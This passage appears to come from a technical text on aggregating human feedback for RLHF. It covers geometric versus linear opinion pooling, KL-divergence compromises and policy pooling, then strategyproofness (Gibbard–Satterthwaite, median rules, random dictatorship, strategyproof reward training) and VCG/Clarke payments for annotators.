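Geometric pooling removes the cycle. Each annotator's log-odds sum to zero around any cycle, so the log-odds averaged across annotators do too, and a single reward can reproduce all the pooled probabilities exactly.

A probability also contains more information than a choice. In the population where 60% favour y over y′ by 2 points and 40% favour y′ by 4, no method can reliably identify y′ as having the higher average reward from one choice per annotator. One probability per annotator is enough, because averaging the log-odds gives y a probability of 0.401, which correctly favours y′.

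However, this requires very precise reports. Raising a report from 98% to 99% changes the log-odds about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, and a report of 100% makes them infinite. Park and colleagues tested personalised reward models and aggregated rewards, but not probabilistic feedback, so they provide no evidence that annotators can be this precise.

### Why the constants cancel

The result for pairs extends to any number of responses. Suppose annotators' probabilities follow the Luce model with weights exp(rᵢ(y)), so that

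pᵢ(y) = exp(rᵢ(y)) / Zᵢ, where Zᵢ = Σ exp(rᵢ(z)), summed over all responses z.

With weights wᵢ that sum to 1, the geometric pool is proportional to

Π pᵢ(y)^(wᵢ) = exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ(y)) / Π Zᵢ^(wᵢ).

The denominator is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The pooled opinion is therefore that of someone whose reward for each response is the weighted average of the annotators' rewards.

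That is why, in the running example, the geometric pool ties b and c, which have equal total rewards, while the linear pool ranks c higher.

Park and colleagues state that the same equivalence holds for every α if all annotators' rewards share a lower bound. That is, pooling the opinions should give the same distribution as first combining the rewards with their formula A(r) and then taking exponentials. But for α other than 0, the two calculations give probabilities proportional to

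(Σ exp(αrᵢ(y)) / Zᵢ^α)^(1/α) and (Σ exp(αrᵢ(y)))^(1/α).

These agree if every Zᵢ is the same. Otherwise, pooling opinions gives annotators different weights. The published proof switches from a lower bound to an upper bound, then wrongly assumes a shared bound makes the Zᵢ equal. For example, two annotators with rewards of (2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0) share both bounds, but their Zᵢ are 9.4 and 15.8.

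The running example is a counterexample, because every annotator's lowest reward is 0 but Z is 23.8 for annotator 1 and 11.1 for the other two.

| α | Probabilities of a, b, c from combined rewards | From pooled opinions |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.405, 0.405, 0.189 |
| −1 | 0.346, 0.327, 0.327 | 0.430, 0.330, 0.240 |
| 0 | 0.411, 0.294, 0.294 | 0.411, 0.294, 0.294 |
| 1 | 0.517, 0.241, 0.241 | 0.393, 0.290, 0.317 |

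Pooling opinions amounts to subtracting log Zᵢ from each annotator's rewards before combining them. This removes one difficulty with rules such as max-min, because adding a constant to someone's rewards no longer changes the result. But it sets each annotator's zero by a convention unrelated to how well off they are, and that zero depends on which responses are on the list. For example, a and b were tied under the pool that takes the lowest probability. If a fourth response is added, with a reward of 3 from annotator 2 and −5 from the others, b leads a by 2.8 to 1. Only the geometric pool avoids this dependence on the list, for the same reason that only a weighted sum of rewards does.

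### Two directions of divergence

Both pools also arise as compromises that stay as close as possible to everyone's opinion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) is an average under p, so swapping p and q changes its value. Suppose a group wants the distribution q with the smallest weighted average divergence from its members' opinions. If the members' opinions come first, the average is

Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ q) = Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ P_lin) + KL(P_lin ‖ q),

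where P_lin is the linear pool. This holds because q appears on the left only through the sum of −P_lin(x) log q(x) over x. The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is smallest, at zero, when q is the linear pool. If q comes first, the average is

Σ wᵢ KL(q ‖ pᵢ) = KL(q ‖ P_geo) − log c,

where P_geo is the geometric pool and c is the sum over x of Π pᵢ(x)^(wᵢ). The best q is now the geometric pool. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) states both identities for general probability distributions.

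KL(pᵢ ‖ q) is large when q nearly excludes something that member i considers likely, so minimising it produces a distribution that covers everyone's favourites. KL(q ‖ pᵢ) is large when q favours something that member i nearly excludes, which is why a very small probability is almost a veto in the geometric pool. If the opinions are exponentials of rewards, then

KL(q ‖ pᵢ) = log Zᵢ − E[rᵢ] − H(q),

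where the average E is over responses drawn from q, and H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out it is. Minimising the average of this divergence means maximising average reward plus entropy. That is the RLHF objective with β = 1 and a base policy that produces every response equally often.

The names "forward" and "reverse" can refer to either direction of the KL divergence, depending on the paper. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls KL(pᵢ ‖ q) the forward divergence, while *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses that name for KL(q ‖ pᵢ).

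Park and colleagues wrongly state that their pool at α = 0 minimises the total KL divergence with the annotators' opinions first. Minimising that divergence gives the linear pool, which is α = 1. Their own appendix derives this divergence as the limit at α = 1, and their argument for other values of α is sound. At α = 0, the pooled distribution should come first. The error matters because they also use the divergence to measure each annotator's loss in a payment scheme. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, give a version of the whole family with both directions correct.

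Another way to choose between pools is by how well they predict. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that, for α between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the pooled probability is never below the average of the individual logarithms, whatever the outcome. For the geometric pool, this follows because the constant c can't exceed 1. Outside that range, the guarantee fails for some sets of opinions. It fails narrowly in the running example at α = −∞, where outcome c gets a pooled probability of 0.1892 but the geometric mean of its three individual probabilities is 0.1898. This is a reason to avoid extreme values of α when forecasting, but it doesn't favour either of the two standard pools.

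### Pooling trained policies

Developers can also pool policies instead of opinions. Suppose they train a separate policy πᵢ on each annotator's reward, starting from the same base policy π₀ and using the same β. Each optimal policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(rᵢ(x, y) / β), so with weights that sum to 1,

Π πᵢ(y | x)^(wᵢ) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ(x, y) / β).

Training on the average reward would produce exactly this policy. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) proves this for advertisers who bid for influence over a shared text, with weights proportional to their bids. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) extends the result to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

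With β = 0.1 and equal base probabilities in the running example, each annotator's own policy produces their favourite more than 99.9% of the time. The linear pool of the three policies therefore produces each response a third of the time, as if it picked an annotator at random for each answer. The geometric pool produces response a 93% of the time.

This 93% depends on probabilities too small to observe. Annotator 2's policy produces response a about twice in a billion samples. If imperfect training reduced that to once in a trillion, the pool would produce response a only 52% of the time, though nobody could tell the two policies apart by sampling. The identity is exact for optimal policies, but when strong training has made each policy nearly deterministic, tiny errors in their probabilities can change the pooled result substantially.

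Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, used the same idea to avoid retraining a model for every set of weights. They trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then combined their probabilities while generating text. With equal weights, this achieved 12.8% more overall reward than averaging the models' parameters. Retraining on the weighted reward balanced harmlessness and humour better, but required more training.

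Their method pools one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which can give different results from pooling whole responses. Suppose two responses begin with "Yes" and give different reasons, and a third is "No". One policy produces them with probabilities of 0.49, 0.01 and 0.5, and another with 0.01, 0.49 and 0.5. Pooling whole responses geometrically gives "No" a probability of 0.78, because each "Yes" response has a probability of only 0.01 under one of the policies. Pooling by token gives "No" a probability of 0.5, because both policies start with "Yes" half the time.

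Chan and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 when they combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Pooling by token favoured generic endings such as "a great guy" over names that fit both prompts. Across 200 completions, the probabilities from pooling whole responses correlated at 0.96 with those from a prompt for someone who was both a physicist and an author, compared with 0.09 for pooling by token. Chan and colleagues propose a sampling method that approaches the whole-response pool as the number of samples grows.

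### A factor that applies to every policy

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base policy as a prior and exp(r / β) as evidence. Multiplying the two and rescaling, as Bayes' rule requires, gives the optimal policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof of this result.

Adding the same term s(x, y), such as a penalty for unsafe responses, to everyone's reward multiplies each policy by exp(s / β) before rescaling, just as shared evidence would. Because the geometric pool is externally Bayesian, developers get the same final policy whether they apply the penalty before or after pooling.

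With the linear pool, a penalty can work or fail depending on whether the developers apply it before or after pooling. If they penalise a by 0.2 in the running example, the geometric pool's probability for a falls from 0.93 to 0.65 in either order. The linear pool's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.06 if they penalise the pooled policy, but stays at 0.33 if they penalise each annotator's policy first, because annotator 1's policy still produces a almost every time.

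If the developers instead treat n policies like experts with independent evidence, with π₀ as their shared prior, the multiplicative rule gives

π₀(y | x) · exp(Σ rᵢ(x, y) / β), up to rescaling,

which is the policy for the total reward instead of the average. It is also what training on the average reward would give if the developers divided β by n. For beliefs, the choice between the two rules depends on how much evidence the experts share. For rewards there is no such fact to discover, and the choice only determines how far the policy may drift.

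### A preference is not a belief

*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) notes that a single aggregation rule can describe forming a belief, making a choice or combining many people's preferences. However, a good argument for the rule in one case may fail in another.

Beliefs can turn out to be right or wrong, but when annotator 3 gives c a probability of 0.665, no later event can show whether c was the best response. We therefore can't judge whether the annotator is calibrated or set weights from a track record. This also undermines the defence of the geometric pool's near-veto, because an annotator who gives a response a tiny probability may simply dislike it. Chan and colleagues found that geometric pooling of language models was consistently more accurate than averaging their probabilities, but tastes can't be scored for accuracy.

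A pooled probability can also be higher than the probability any party gave. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* gives an example in which one party gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The geometric pool gives the first token 0.56. This is reasonable if the probabilities express rewards, because the first token is the best compromise, but it is a mistake if both parties literally want that token half the time.

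Removing a response from the list is one counterpart, for tastes, of updating on evidence. Under the Luce model, removing b leaves the ratio between the probabilities of choosing a and c unchanged, just as learning that b is false would. With the geometric pool, a beats c by 58% to 42% whether annotators judge the pair or all three responses. With the linear pool, a leads c by 55% to 45% when they judge all three, but loses narrowly when they judge only the pair. However, the Luce model is doubtful for near-duplicates. If someone chooses a and b equally often, the model implies that they would choose a only a third of the time after a copy of b was added, but most people would presumably still choose a about half the time.

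External Bayesianity requires everyone to multiply by the same factor, so it doesn't apply when annotators react differently to a new fact about a response. If they discover that b contains an error, one who cares about accuracy might lower its reward by 3 points and another by only half a point. The geometric pool still lowers b's reward by the average amount, but the justification has to come from the case for adding rewards.

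### Evidence or authority

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider, provide evidence, or have authority to decide because they represent the public.

The theory of opinion pooling fits best when annotators provide evidence about facts, such as whether a medication dose is correct. Coyne thinks a yes-or-no label is usually enough in these cases, because a majority of fairly reliable judges is likely to be right. But a yes-or-no label leaves out how confident each judge is. If a pharmacist is 99% sure that a dose is wrong and two other people are 55% sure that it is right, the majority says it is right, while the geometric pool gives an 80% chance that it is wrong.

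Annotators can also provide evidence about what a community thinks. Coyne's example is whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music. He recommends keeping the percentage of annotators who say yes, which is a linear pool. The share of people who are offended is an average over people, which a representative sample estimates directly. If 60% are certain something is offensive and 40% are certain it is not, the linear pool gives 60%, while the geometric pool is undefined.

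Coyne argues that when reasonable people persistently disagree on a question and no independent standard settles it, annotators' judgments can't be treated as evidence. Developers can still rely on their own judgment, which he thinks is appropriate for a model's tone. For political controversies, he prefers to give authority to a randomly chosen, representative panel. Developers can't claim such authority for annotators they selected for agreeing with them. OpenAI selected annotators this way for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF.

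When annotators have authority, the pooling rule distributes power among them. In the population split 60–40, the geometric pool lets the minority win because its members care twice as much. That is an advantage if the aim is to maximise total welfare, but hard to defend if every annotator is entitled to an equal vote. Coyne considers majority rule a natural starting point, but says choosing a rule takes further moral argument.

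Many judgments combine beliefs and tastes, and these can't always be pooled together. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) cites a 1995 theorem by the economist Philippe Mongin showing that when people differ in both, only a dictatorship can respect unanimous preferences between uncertain prospects and also follow expected-utility theory.

For example, suppose one response advises a town to hold a referendum on a new road, and another advises it to let the council decide. One annotator wants the road and thinks a referendum has an 80% chance of approving it. The other opposes the road equally strongly and puts the chance at 20%. Both give the council a 50% chance of approving it, so both prefer the referendum, even if it has a small cost. But averaging their beliefs gives the referendum a 50% chance too, and averaging their tastes makes the road neither good nor bad. The only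 remaining difference between the options is the referendum's cost, so the group prefers the council.

Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators, instructions and aggregation method for each. Developers could then ask one group whether a response is accurate and another whether its tone is acceptable. They would still have to decide how much each answer counts towards the reward, which Coyne treats as another question to settle by the developers' judgment, by evidence or by public authority.

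## Truthful reporting without payments

When annotators report their rewards and the response with the highest total wins, an annotator can gain by exaggerating. In the running example, annotator 3 can report 3.5 for c instead of 2. This raises c's total to 4.5, so c beats a and annotator 3 gets a response worth 2 points instead of 1.

Limiting the scale doesn't prevent this. If no report may exceed 3, annotator 3 can report 3 for c and 0 for the others, and c wins 4 points to 3. Asking for comparisons instead of numbers doesn't help either. If annotator 3 picks c every time, instead of answering honestly with Bradley–Terry noise, c's Borda score rises from 0.488 to 0.553 and a's falls from 0.537 to 0.492, so the fitted reward ranks c first.

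A rule is *strategyproof* if no annotator can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that very few voting rules are strategyproof. Any rule that uses rankings to pick a single winner, without using chance, has at least one of three defects: someone can manipulate it, it has a dictator who always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes, or it has at most two possible outcomes (restated in Gibbard, 1977, *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*). Gibbard's original proof also covers other kinds of report, such as scores.

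Annotators can manipulate the Borda count by misreporting their rankings. Suppose three annotators rank three responses in the order a, b, c and two rank them b, a, c. With two points for first place and one for second, a beats b by 8 points to 7. If one of the two who prefer b reports b, c, a instead, a and b tie at 7. If both do, b wins. This works because the Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so moving c can change whether a or b wins.

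The theorem follows from Arrow's. Suppose a strategyproof rule chooses among at least three responses, each of which wins in some profile, and nobody reports ties. If x wins and one annotator then changes their ranking without moving anything from below x to above it, x must still win. Suppose y won instead. The annotator must have ranked x above y before the change, because otherwise someone whose true ranking was the old one could gain by reporting the new one. They must also rank y above x after the change, or someone with the new ranking could gain by reporting the old one. So y moved from below x to above it, which we assumed did not happen.

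It follows that x wins whenever everyone ranks it first, because we can start from a profile in which x wins, move x to the top of every ranking, and rearrange the rest without lifting anything above x. Similarly, if everyone ranks the same few responses above all the others, one of those few must win. Suppose some other response won instead. We could move one of the few to first place in every ranking without lifting anything above the winner, so the winner would not change. But this contradicts the first result, which says that a response everyone ranks first must win.

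We can now construct a group ranking. To compare x and y, move both to the top of every annotator's ranking, keep their order, and see which one wins. This group ranking meets Arrow's conditions:

- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers x to y, x ends up first in every ranking and wins.
- *Independence*: rearranging the responses below x and y can't change which of them wins.
- *Transitivity*: if we move x, y and z to the top, one of them wins, say x. It still wins if everyone moves y or z down to third place, so the group ranks x above both, and there can be no cycle.

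Arrow's theorem implies that some annotator dictates the group ranking. That annotator also dictates the original rule. Suppose y won when the dictator's favourite was x. Then y would still win after x and y moved to the top of every ranking, so the group would rank y above x. This contradicts the dictator's preference, which the group ranking must follow.

### Median rules

The theorem assumes that annotators may have any ranking. If their preferences are single-peaked, asking each annotator for their favourite and choosing the median is strategyproof.

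Suppose five annotators want answers of 50, 100, 150, 300 and 400 words. The median is 150. The annotator who wants 300 words can't bring the result closer to 300 by misreporting, because any report above 150 leaves the median unchanged and any report below 150 lowers it. The average is 200, and the same annotator could raise it to 300 by reporting 800.

*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) considers rules that ask only for each person's favourite, treat everyone equally and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. It shows that such a rule is strategyproof only if it takes the median of the real ballots and a smaller number of fixed ones. For example, adding four fixed ballots of 120 words to five real ones makes the result 120 words unless all five annotators want answers longer than that or all five want them shorter. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness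 under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects these fixed ballots with an equivalent description that lists, for each length, the groups of annotators that can keep the result at or below it. Under the ordinary median of five, any three annotators can do so.

When responses differ in several ways, developers can hold a separate vote on each feature. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls the yes-or-no version *voting by committees*. It is strategyproof if preferences are *separable*, meaning that whether someone wants a feature doesn't depend on the response's other features. But it can violate unanimity. For example, a response could include a joke, a worked example and a list of sources, and each of three annotators might value a different one at 3 points and lose 1 point for each of the other two. Every feature then loses its vote by two to one,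 so the response includes none of them and is worth 0 to everyone, even though a response with all three would be worth 1 point to everyone.

Separability is also a strong assumption, because someone may want sources only in a long answer, or a joke only in a short one. The economists Kim Border and James Jordan studied a class of preferences in which features can interact this way. They proved that, for that class, the only strategyproof rules that choose everyone's favourite when they all share one are dictatorships.

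### Lotteries

Another way to avoid a dictator is to use chance. *Random dictatorship* draws one annotator at random and picks that annotator's favourite outcome. Nobody gains by lying, because a report matters only when its author is drawn, and an honest report then gets them their favourite outcome.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule for turning strict rankings into probabilities of choosing each option is a random mixture of two kinds of rule. Strategyproof here means that honesty maximises each person's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits their ranking. The first kind, a *unilateral* rule, considers only one person's ballot. The second, a *duple* rule, can choose only between two fixed options. For example, drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of duple rules.

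A variant draws two responses at random and lets a randomly drawn annotator choose between them. It is also strategyproof, and it selects each response with probability proportional to its Borda score. The Borda count can therefore be manipulated only because it always picks the response with the highest score. In the example with 8 points for a and 7 for b, an annotator who falsely reports b, c, a leaves b's probability at 7/15 and shifts a probability of 1/15 from a to c, the response they like least.

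With at least three responses, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that never picks a response when everyone prefers another. But it can still produce a lottery when everyone prefers a different lottery. In the example with the joke, the worked example and the sources, each annotator gains 3 points a third of the time under random dictatorship and loses 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1/3. Tossing a coin for each feature would give everyone an average of 1/2. Gibbard proved that an outright dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that never produces a lottery when everyone prefers another.

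He thought all these mixtures "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". The objection is weaker for a language model than for a single election, because a model answers many prompts and a lottery gives each view a proportional share of the answers. That may be fair for tone or style, but if 2% of annotators prefer a dangerous answer, users will get it 2% of the time.

### Strategic annotators in reward training

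*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to reward training. In its model, each of k annotators judges n fixed pairs of responses. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of d features, and their choices have Bradley–Terry noise. A strategic annotator cares about the resulting policy and can answer as if they had different weights. The developers want to maximise average reward.

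Suppose response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). Annotator 1 has the weights (1, 0) and annotator 2 has (0, 1), so a wins with a total of 1 to b's 0.75. But annotator 1 prefers b, valuing it at 0.75 and a at 0.5. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature and answers according to the weights (1, −1), a's total falls to 0.5 and b wins. A similar misreport works against max-min training.

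One strategic annotator can eliminate nearly all the welfare. Suppose ten annotators assign rewards of 1 to option a and 0 to option b, while an eleventh assigns 0 to a and 0.01 to b. If b has a feature that nobody cares about, the eleventh can pretend to value it enough to give b a reward slightly above 10. Option b then wins, and the true total reward falls from 10 to 0.01. This worst case requires the honest annotators' preferences to be only a tenth as strong as the method allows anyone to report. If their preferences were as strong as the limit allows, one liar could not outweigh them.

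Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average reward, where k is the number of people. For methods that don't use chance, this follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either have a dictator or have at most two possible outcomes. A dictator's favourite response may be worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, while another response is worth nearly 1 to the dictator and 1 to everyone else. If the rule has only two possible outcomes, both may be nearly worthless.

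The proof for methods that use chance wrongly treats every unilateral rule as a dictatorship. Tossing a coin between the top two responses of a randomly drawn annotator is also strategyproof. In the paper's example, annotators have different favourites but share a second choice that is nearly as good, so the coin toss achieves about half of the best reward. Changing the example so that each annotator ranks many personal near-favourites above the shared compromise restores the bound, at least for methods that use only rankings.

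### The median of estimates

To avoid this bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developers can set the average level of each feature independently, within fixed limits. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately from their own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the region of weights that the data leave plausible.
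3. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median across annotators, one feature at a time.
4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

With unlimited data, the plausible regions shrink to single points and the algorithm is exactly strategyproof. The best policy sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. An annotator who wants more of a feature but faces a negative median can't make it positive by exaggerating, and pretending to want less could only lower the median.

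The algorithm therefore reduces to a majority vote on each feature and has the same flaw. In the example with the joke, the worked example and the sources, the annotators' weights are (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3). Every median is −1, so the algorithm minimises all three features, although every annotator would prefer to have all three maximised.

With limited data, misreporting can help a little, because estimation error may give a median the wrong sign. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the gain is at most κ√(d/n), where κ is large when the annotator's comparisons provide little information about some possible policies. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

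√(d/k) + κ⋆ · k√(d/n),

where κ⋆ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The same bound holds if annotators exaggerate in whatever way is always safe for them, because such exaggeration keeps the signs of their weights.

If preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, the median approaches the average as more annotators take part, and the first term shrinks. The proof wrongly assumes that this happens in general. For example, if a third of a large population has each of the three weight vectors above, every median stays at −1 and every average at 1/3, however many annotators the developers recruit.

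Keeping the second term small requires a great deal of data from each person. Annotators in the Community Alignment dataset made about 65 comparisons each. With d = 15 features and n = 65 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 0.48, and the bound multiplies this by the number of annotators, which is in the thousands.

### A model's impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues leave the estimation of preferences aside and ask how to combine them truthfully. They also assume linear rewards. Each query z that the model faces after training offers two responses, and α_z is the first response's features minus the second's. An annotator with weights θₙ prefers the first response by α_z · θₙ, and a model with weights θ chooses it with probability σ(α_z · θ). The model's *impact* is the vector

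ψ(θ) = E[α_z (σ(α_z · θ) − ½)],

where the average is over queries. It describes how much of each feature the model delivers compared with tossing a coin between the two responses. The annotator's welfare, measured against the same coin toss, is

Uₙ = E[(α_z · θₙ)(σ(α_z · θ) − ½)] = θₙ · ψ(θ).

An annotator's welfare is linear in the impact because the annotator's weights don't depend on the query and can be taken outside the average over queries. The logistic function makes welfare depend on the model's weights in a complicated way, but only through ψ. Welfare averaged over annotators is their average weight vector times the same impact.

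In the running example, suppose each response has its own feature and the three pairs come up equally often. A model that always follows annotator 1's ranking has an impact of (1/3, 0, −1/3). Multiplying this by the annotators' rewards gives welfare of 1 for annotator 1 and −1/3 for each of the others.

With a finite number of queries, the possible impacts fill a convex polytope, and every point in its interior is the impact of some model. Choosing the model that maximises total welfare is therefore a linear optimisation problem.

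### Voting query by query

Wojtowicz and colleagues use this to find strategyproof rules. Each annotator's reported weights determine which response they vote for on each query. The rule may combine the votes in any way, as long as an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely and a response that gets every vote always wins. Welfare is a sum over queries, and each vote affects only its own query, so an annotator does best by voting honestly on every query, which they do by reporting their true weights.

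This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because each query has only two options. But a real model can produce a vast number of responses to a prompt, and with three or more options a truthful mechanism would again need a dictator, a lottery or restrictions on preferences.

Random dictatorship is the special case in which the probability of each response equals its share of the vote. Drawing one annotator for all queries has the same expected impact as drawing a new one for each query. Developers don't have to train a model for each annotator, because a single model can match the average of the annotators' ideal impacts exactly or as closely as the developers like.

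In the running example, the three ideal impacts average to zero, which is also the impact of a model that tosses a coin for every pair. Random dictatorship behaves differently, picking the majority's choice two-thirds of the time on each pair, but its gains and losses cancel around the cycle. Both therefore give everyone the same expected welfare.

All these voting rules choose the best impact when everyone has identical preferences, a much weaker guarantee than respecting every unanimous preference. If the joke, the worked example and the sources are three separate queries, a majority vote on each again leaves everyone worse off than including all three. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare.

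### When ordinary training is a random dictatorship

Ordinary reward training ignores who made each comparison. Let μ_z be the share of judgments on query z that favour the first response. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss is zero, so

E[(μ_z − σ(α_z · θ))α_z] = 0.

If the queries after training have the same distribution as those in training, the model's impact is therefore E[(μ_z − ½)α_z]. This is what would result from drawing a random annotator for each query and following their choice. The match with a strategyproof random dictatorship requires further conditions:

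- Annotators choose without noise.
- Each annotator supplies the same share of the judgments on every query.
- The fit has no penalty on large weights.
- The final model picks each response with the probability that the fitted reward predicts for annotators.

If annotators' shares vary between queries, the result is still a strategyproof query-by-query vote. Noise matters more because it lets annotators show how strong their preferences are. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, with noise, each annotator gains by exaggerating and always gains more by exaggerating more. The gain is small if everyone already has a clear preference on every query.

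The definition of impact includes the condition on the final model, but usual practice violates that condition. With a small β, the policy favours the more popular response far more strongly than the annotators do. As β shrinks, the policy comes closer to always giving the response with the highest fitted reward, which restores the incentive to manipulate the Borda count. Ordinary training is therefore truthful only in a version that developers seldom use.

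### What truthful rules cost in practice

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much total welfare random dictatorship loses on four sets of human choices. The data cover which patient should receive a kidney, where a food charity should send donations, which language model response is better, and whom a vehicle should spare in trolley problems. The last column below shows how often a linear model of each person correctly predicted that person's held-out choices.

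| | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The margin is the gap between the majority's share and the minority's, so 0.66 means an average split of 83 to 17. The loss is smaller where people agree more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on whether a feature counted for or against an option but differed over how much. In the other two datasets, they often disagreed on whether it counted for or against as well.

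The figure for trolley problems is probably too high. The individual models had an average log loss of 1.005 on the held-out choices, which is worse than the 0.693 they would have had by predicting 50% every time. With about 69 choices per person and 20 features, many of the estimated weights must be mostly noise, and noisy estimates make people appear to disagree more than they do. The food data come from only 19 people.

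The researchers compared three ways of choosing language model responses across 2,387 annotators: maximising total welfare, ordinary training and random dictatorship. All three left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would. When choices were nearly deterministic, random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly. Developers can instead maximise total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, which in effect gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. But this gives annotators a reason to exaggerate how badly a policy would harm them.

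### Evidence on strategic annotators

None of this shows that paid annotators misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that they do, while Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the recorded choices as honest. Participants in the food study had some reason to exaggerate because they had a stake in the charity's work, but their choices alone can't show whether they did. Stanford lists strategic annotation alongside fatigue as a reason feedback may not reflect preferences, but gives no data on how common it is.

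Most paid annotators have little to gain from misreporting, because their pay usually doesn't depend on how the finished model behaves and one person in a large pool has little influence. Suppose 1,000 annotators would each choose response *a* from a pair half the time, but one of them chooses it every time instead. The pooled win probability of *a* rises to 50.05%. Even with β at 0.1, the optimal policy produces *a* only 50.5% of the time.

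A coordinated group is a more serious threat. If 50 of the 1,000 always choose *a*, the pooled probability rises to 52.5% and the policy produces *a* 73% of the time. Strategyproofness usually means only that no single person can gain by misreporting. Under random dictatorship, for example, the three annotators in the case of the joke, the worked example and the sources could all gain by agreeing to say they like all three features. Small panels are also more vulnerable, as are datasets in which a single person judges each prompt.

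People in a public consultation on a political question have a much stronger motive than paid annotators to push the result their way. Developers could test for exaggeration by telling a random half of the participants that their answers will shape a model they will use, then checking whether that half gives more extreme answers.

In ordinary paid annotation work, carelessness seems a more likely problem than strategic misreporting. A median rule or a random dictatorship gives annotators no reason to lie, but it gives them little reason to read two long responses carefully before choosing. Encouraging careful reading requires some reward for effort, such as a payment that depends on what they report.

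## Groves mechanisms and Clarke payments

If annotators pay for their influence in the right way, developers can choose the response with the highest total reward, and no single annotator can gain by misreporting. Economists call such schemes Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms, after the three people who independently developed versions of them.

William Vickrey's 1961 version is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 10, 7 and 4, the winner pays 7. A winner's own bid doesn't affect the price, so bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

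Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, considered goods that everyone shares, such as a park. If people pay in proportion to the demand they report, they understate it and leave the cost to others. Clarke's scheme charges each person a fixed amount, which their own report can't change, plus a variable amount if their report changes how much of the good is produced. The variable amount is the cost of that change minus its reported benefit to everyone else.

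*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) studies a conglomerate whose head makes a decision that affects every division but has to rely on the managers' reports. A manager may lie to get a decision that suits their own division. Groves adds the profits implied by the other managers' reports to each manager's own profits, so that everyone wants the decision that is best for the whole firm. *Incentive-based Decentralization* describes the principle behind all three versions as charging people what their choice costs others, or paying them what others gain from it.

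### The payment and the proof

Let rᵢ(x) be what outcome x is really worth to annotator i, and sᵢ(x) what the annotator says it is worth. Utility is *quasi-linear* if it equals this value minus a payment:

uᵢ = rᵢ(x) − tᵢ.

A negative tᵢ is money that the annotator receives. A Groves mechanism picks the outcome x⋆ with the highest total of reported values and sets

tᵢ = hᵢ − Σ sⱼ(x⋆), summed over everyone except i,

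where hᵢ is any amount that doesn't depend on annotator i's own report. The annotator's utility is then

rᵢ(x⋆) + Σ sⱼ(x⋆) − hᵢ.

Annotator i can't change hᵢ, so they want the outcome that maximises their true value plus the values the others report. The mechanism picks that outcome if i reports truthfully. This holds whatever the others report, so the mechanism is strategyproof.

The Clarke payment sets hᵢ to the highest total the others could have had without annotator i. In the running example, a wins with 4 points, and the payments are as follows.

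| | Others' best total | Others' total under a | Payment | Value of a minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 3 (from c) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Annotator 2 | 4 (from a) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 3 (from a or b) | 3 | 0 | 1 |

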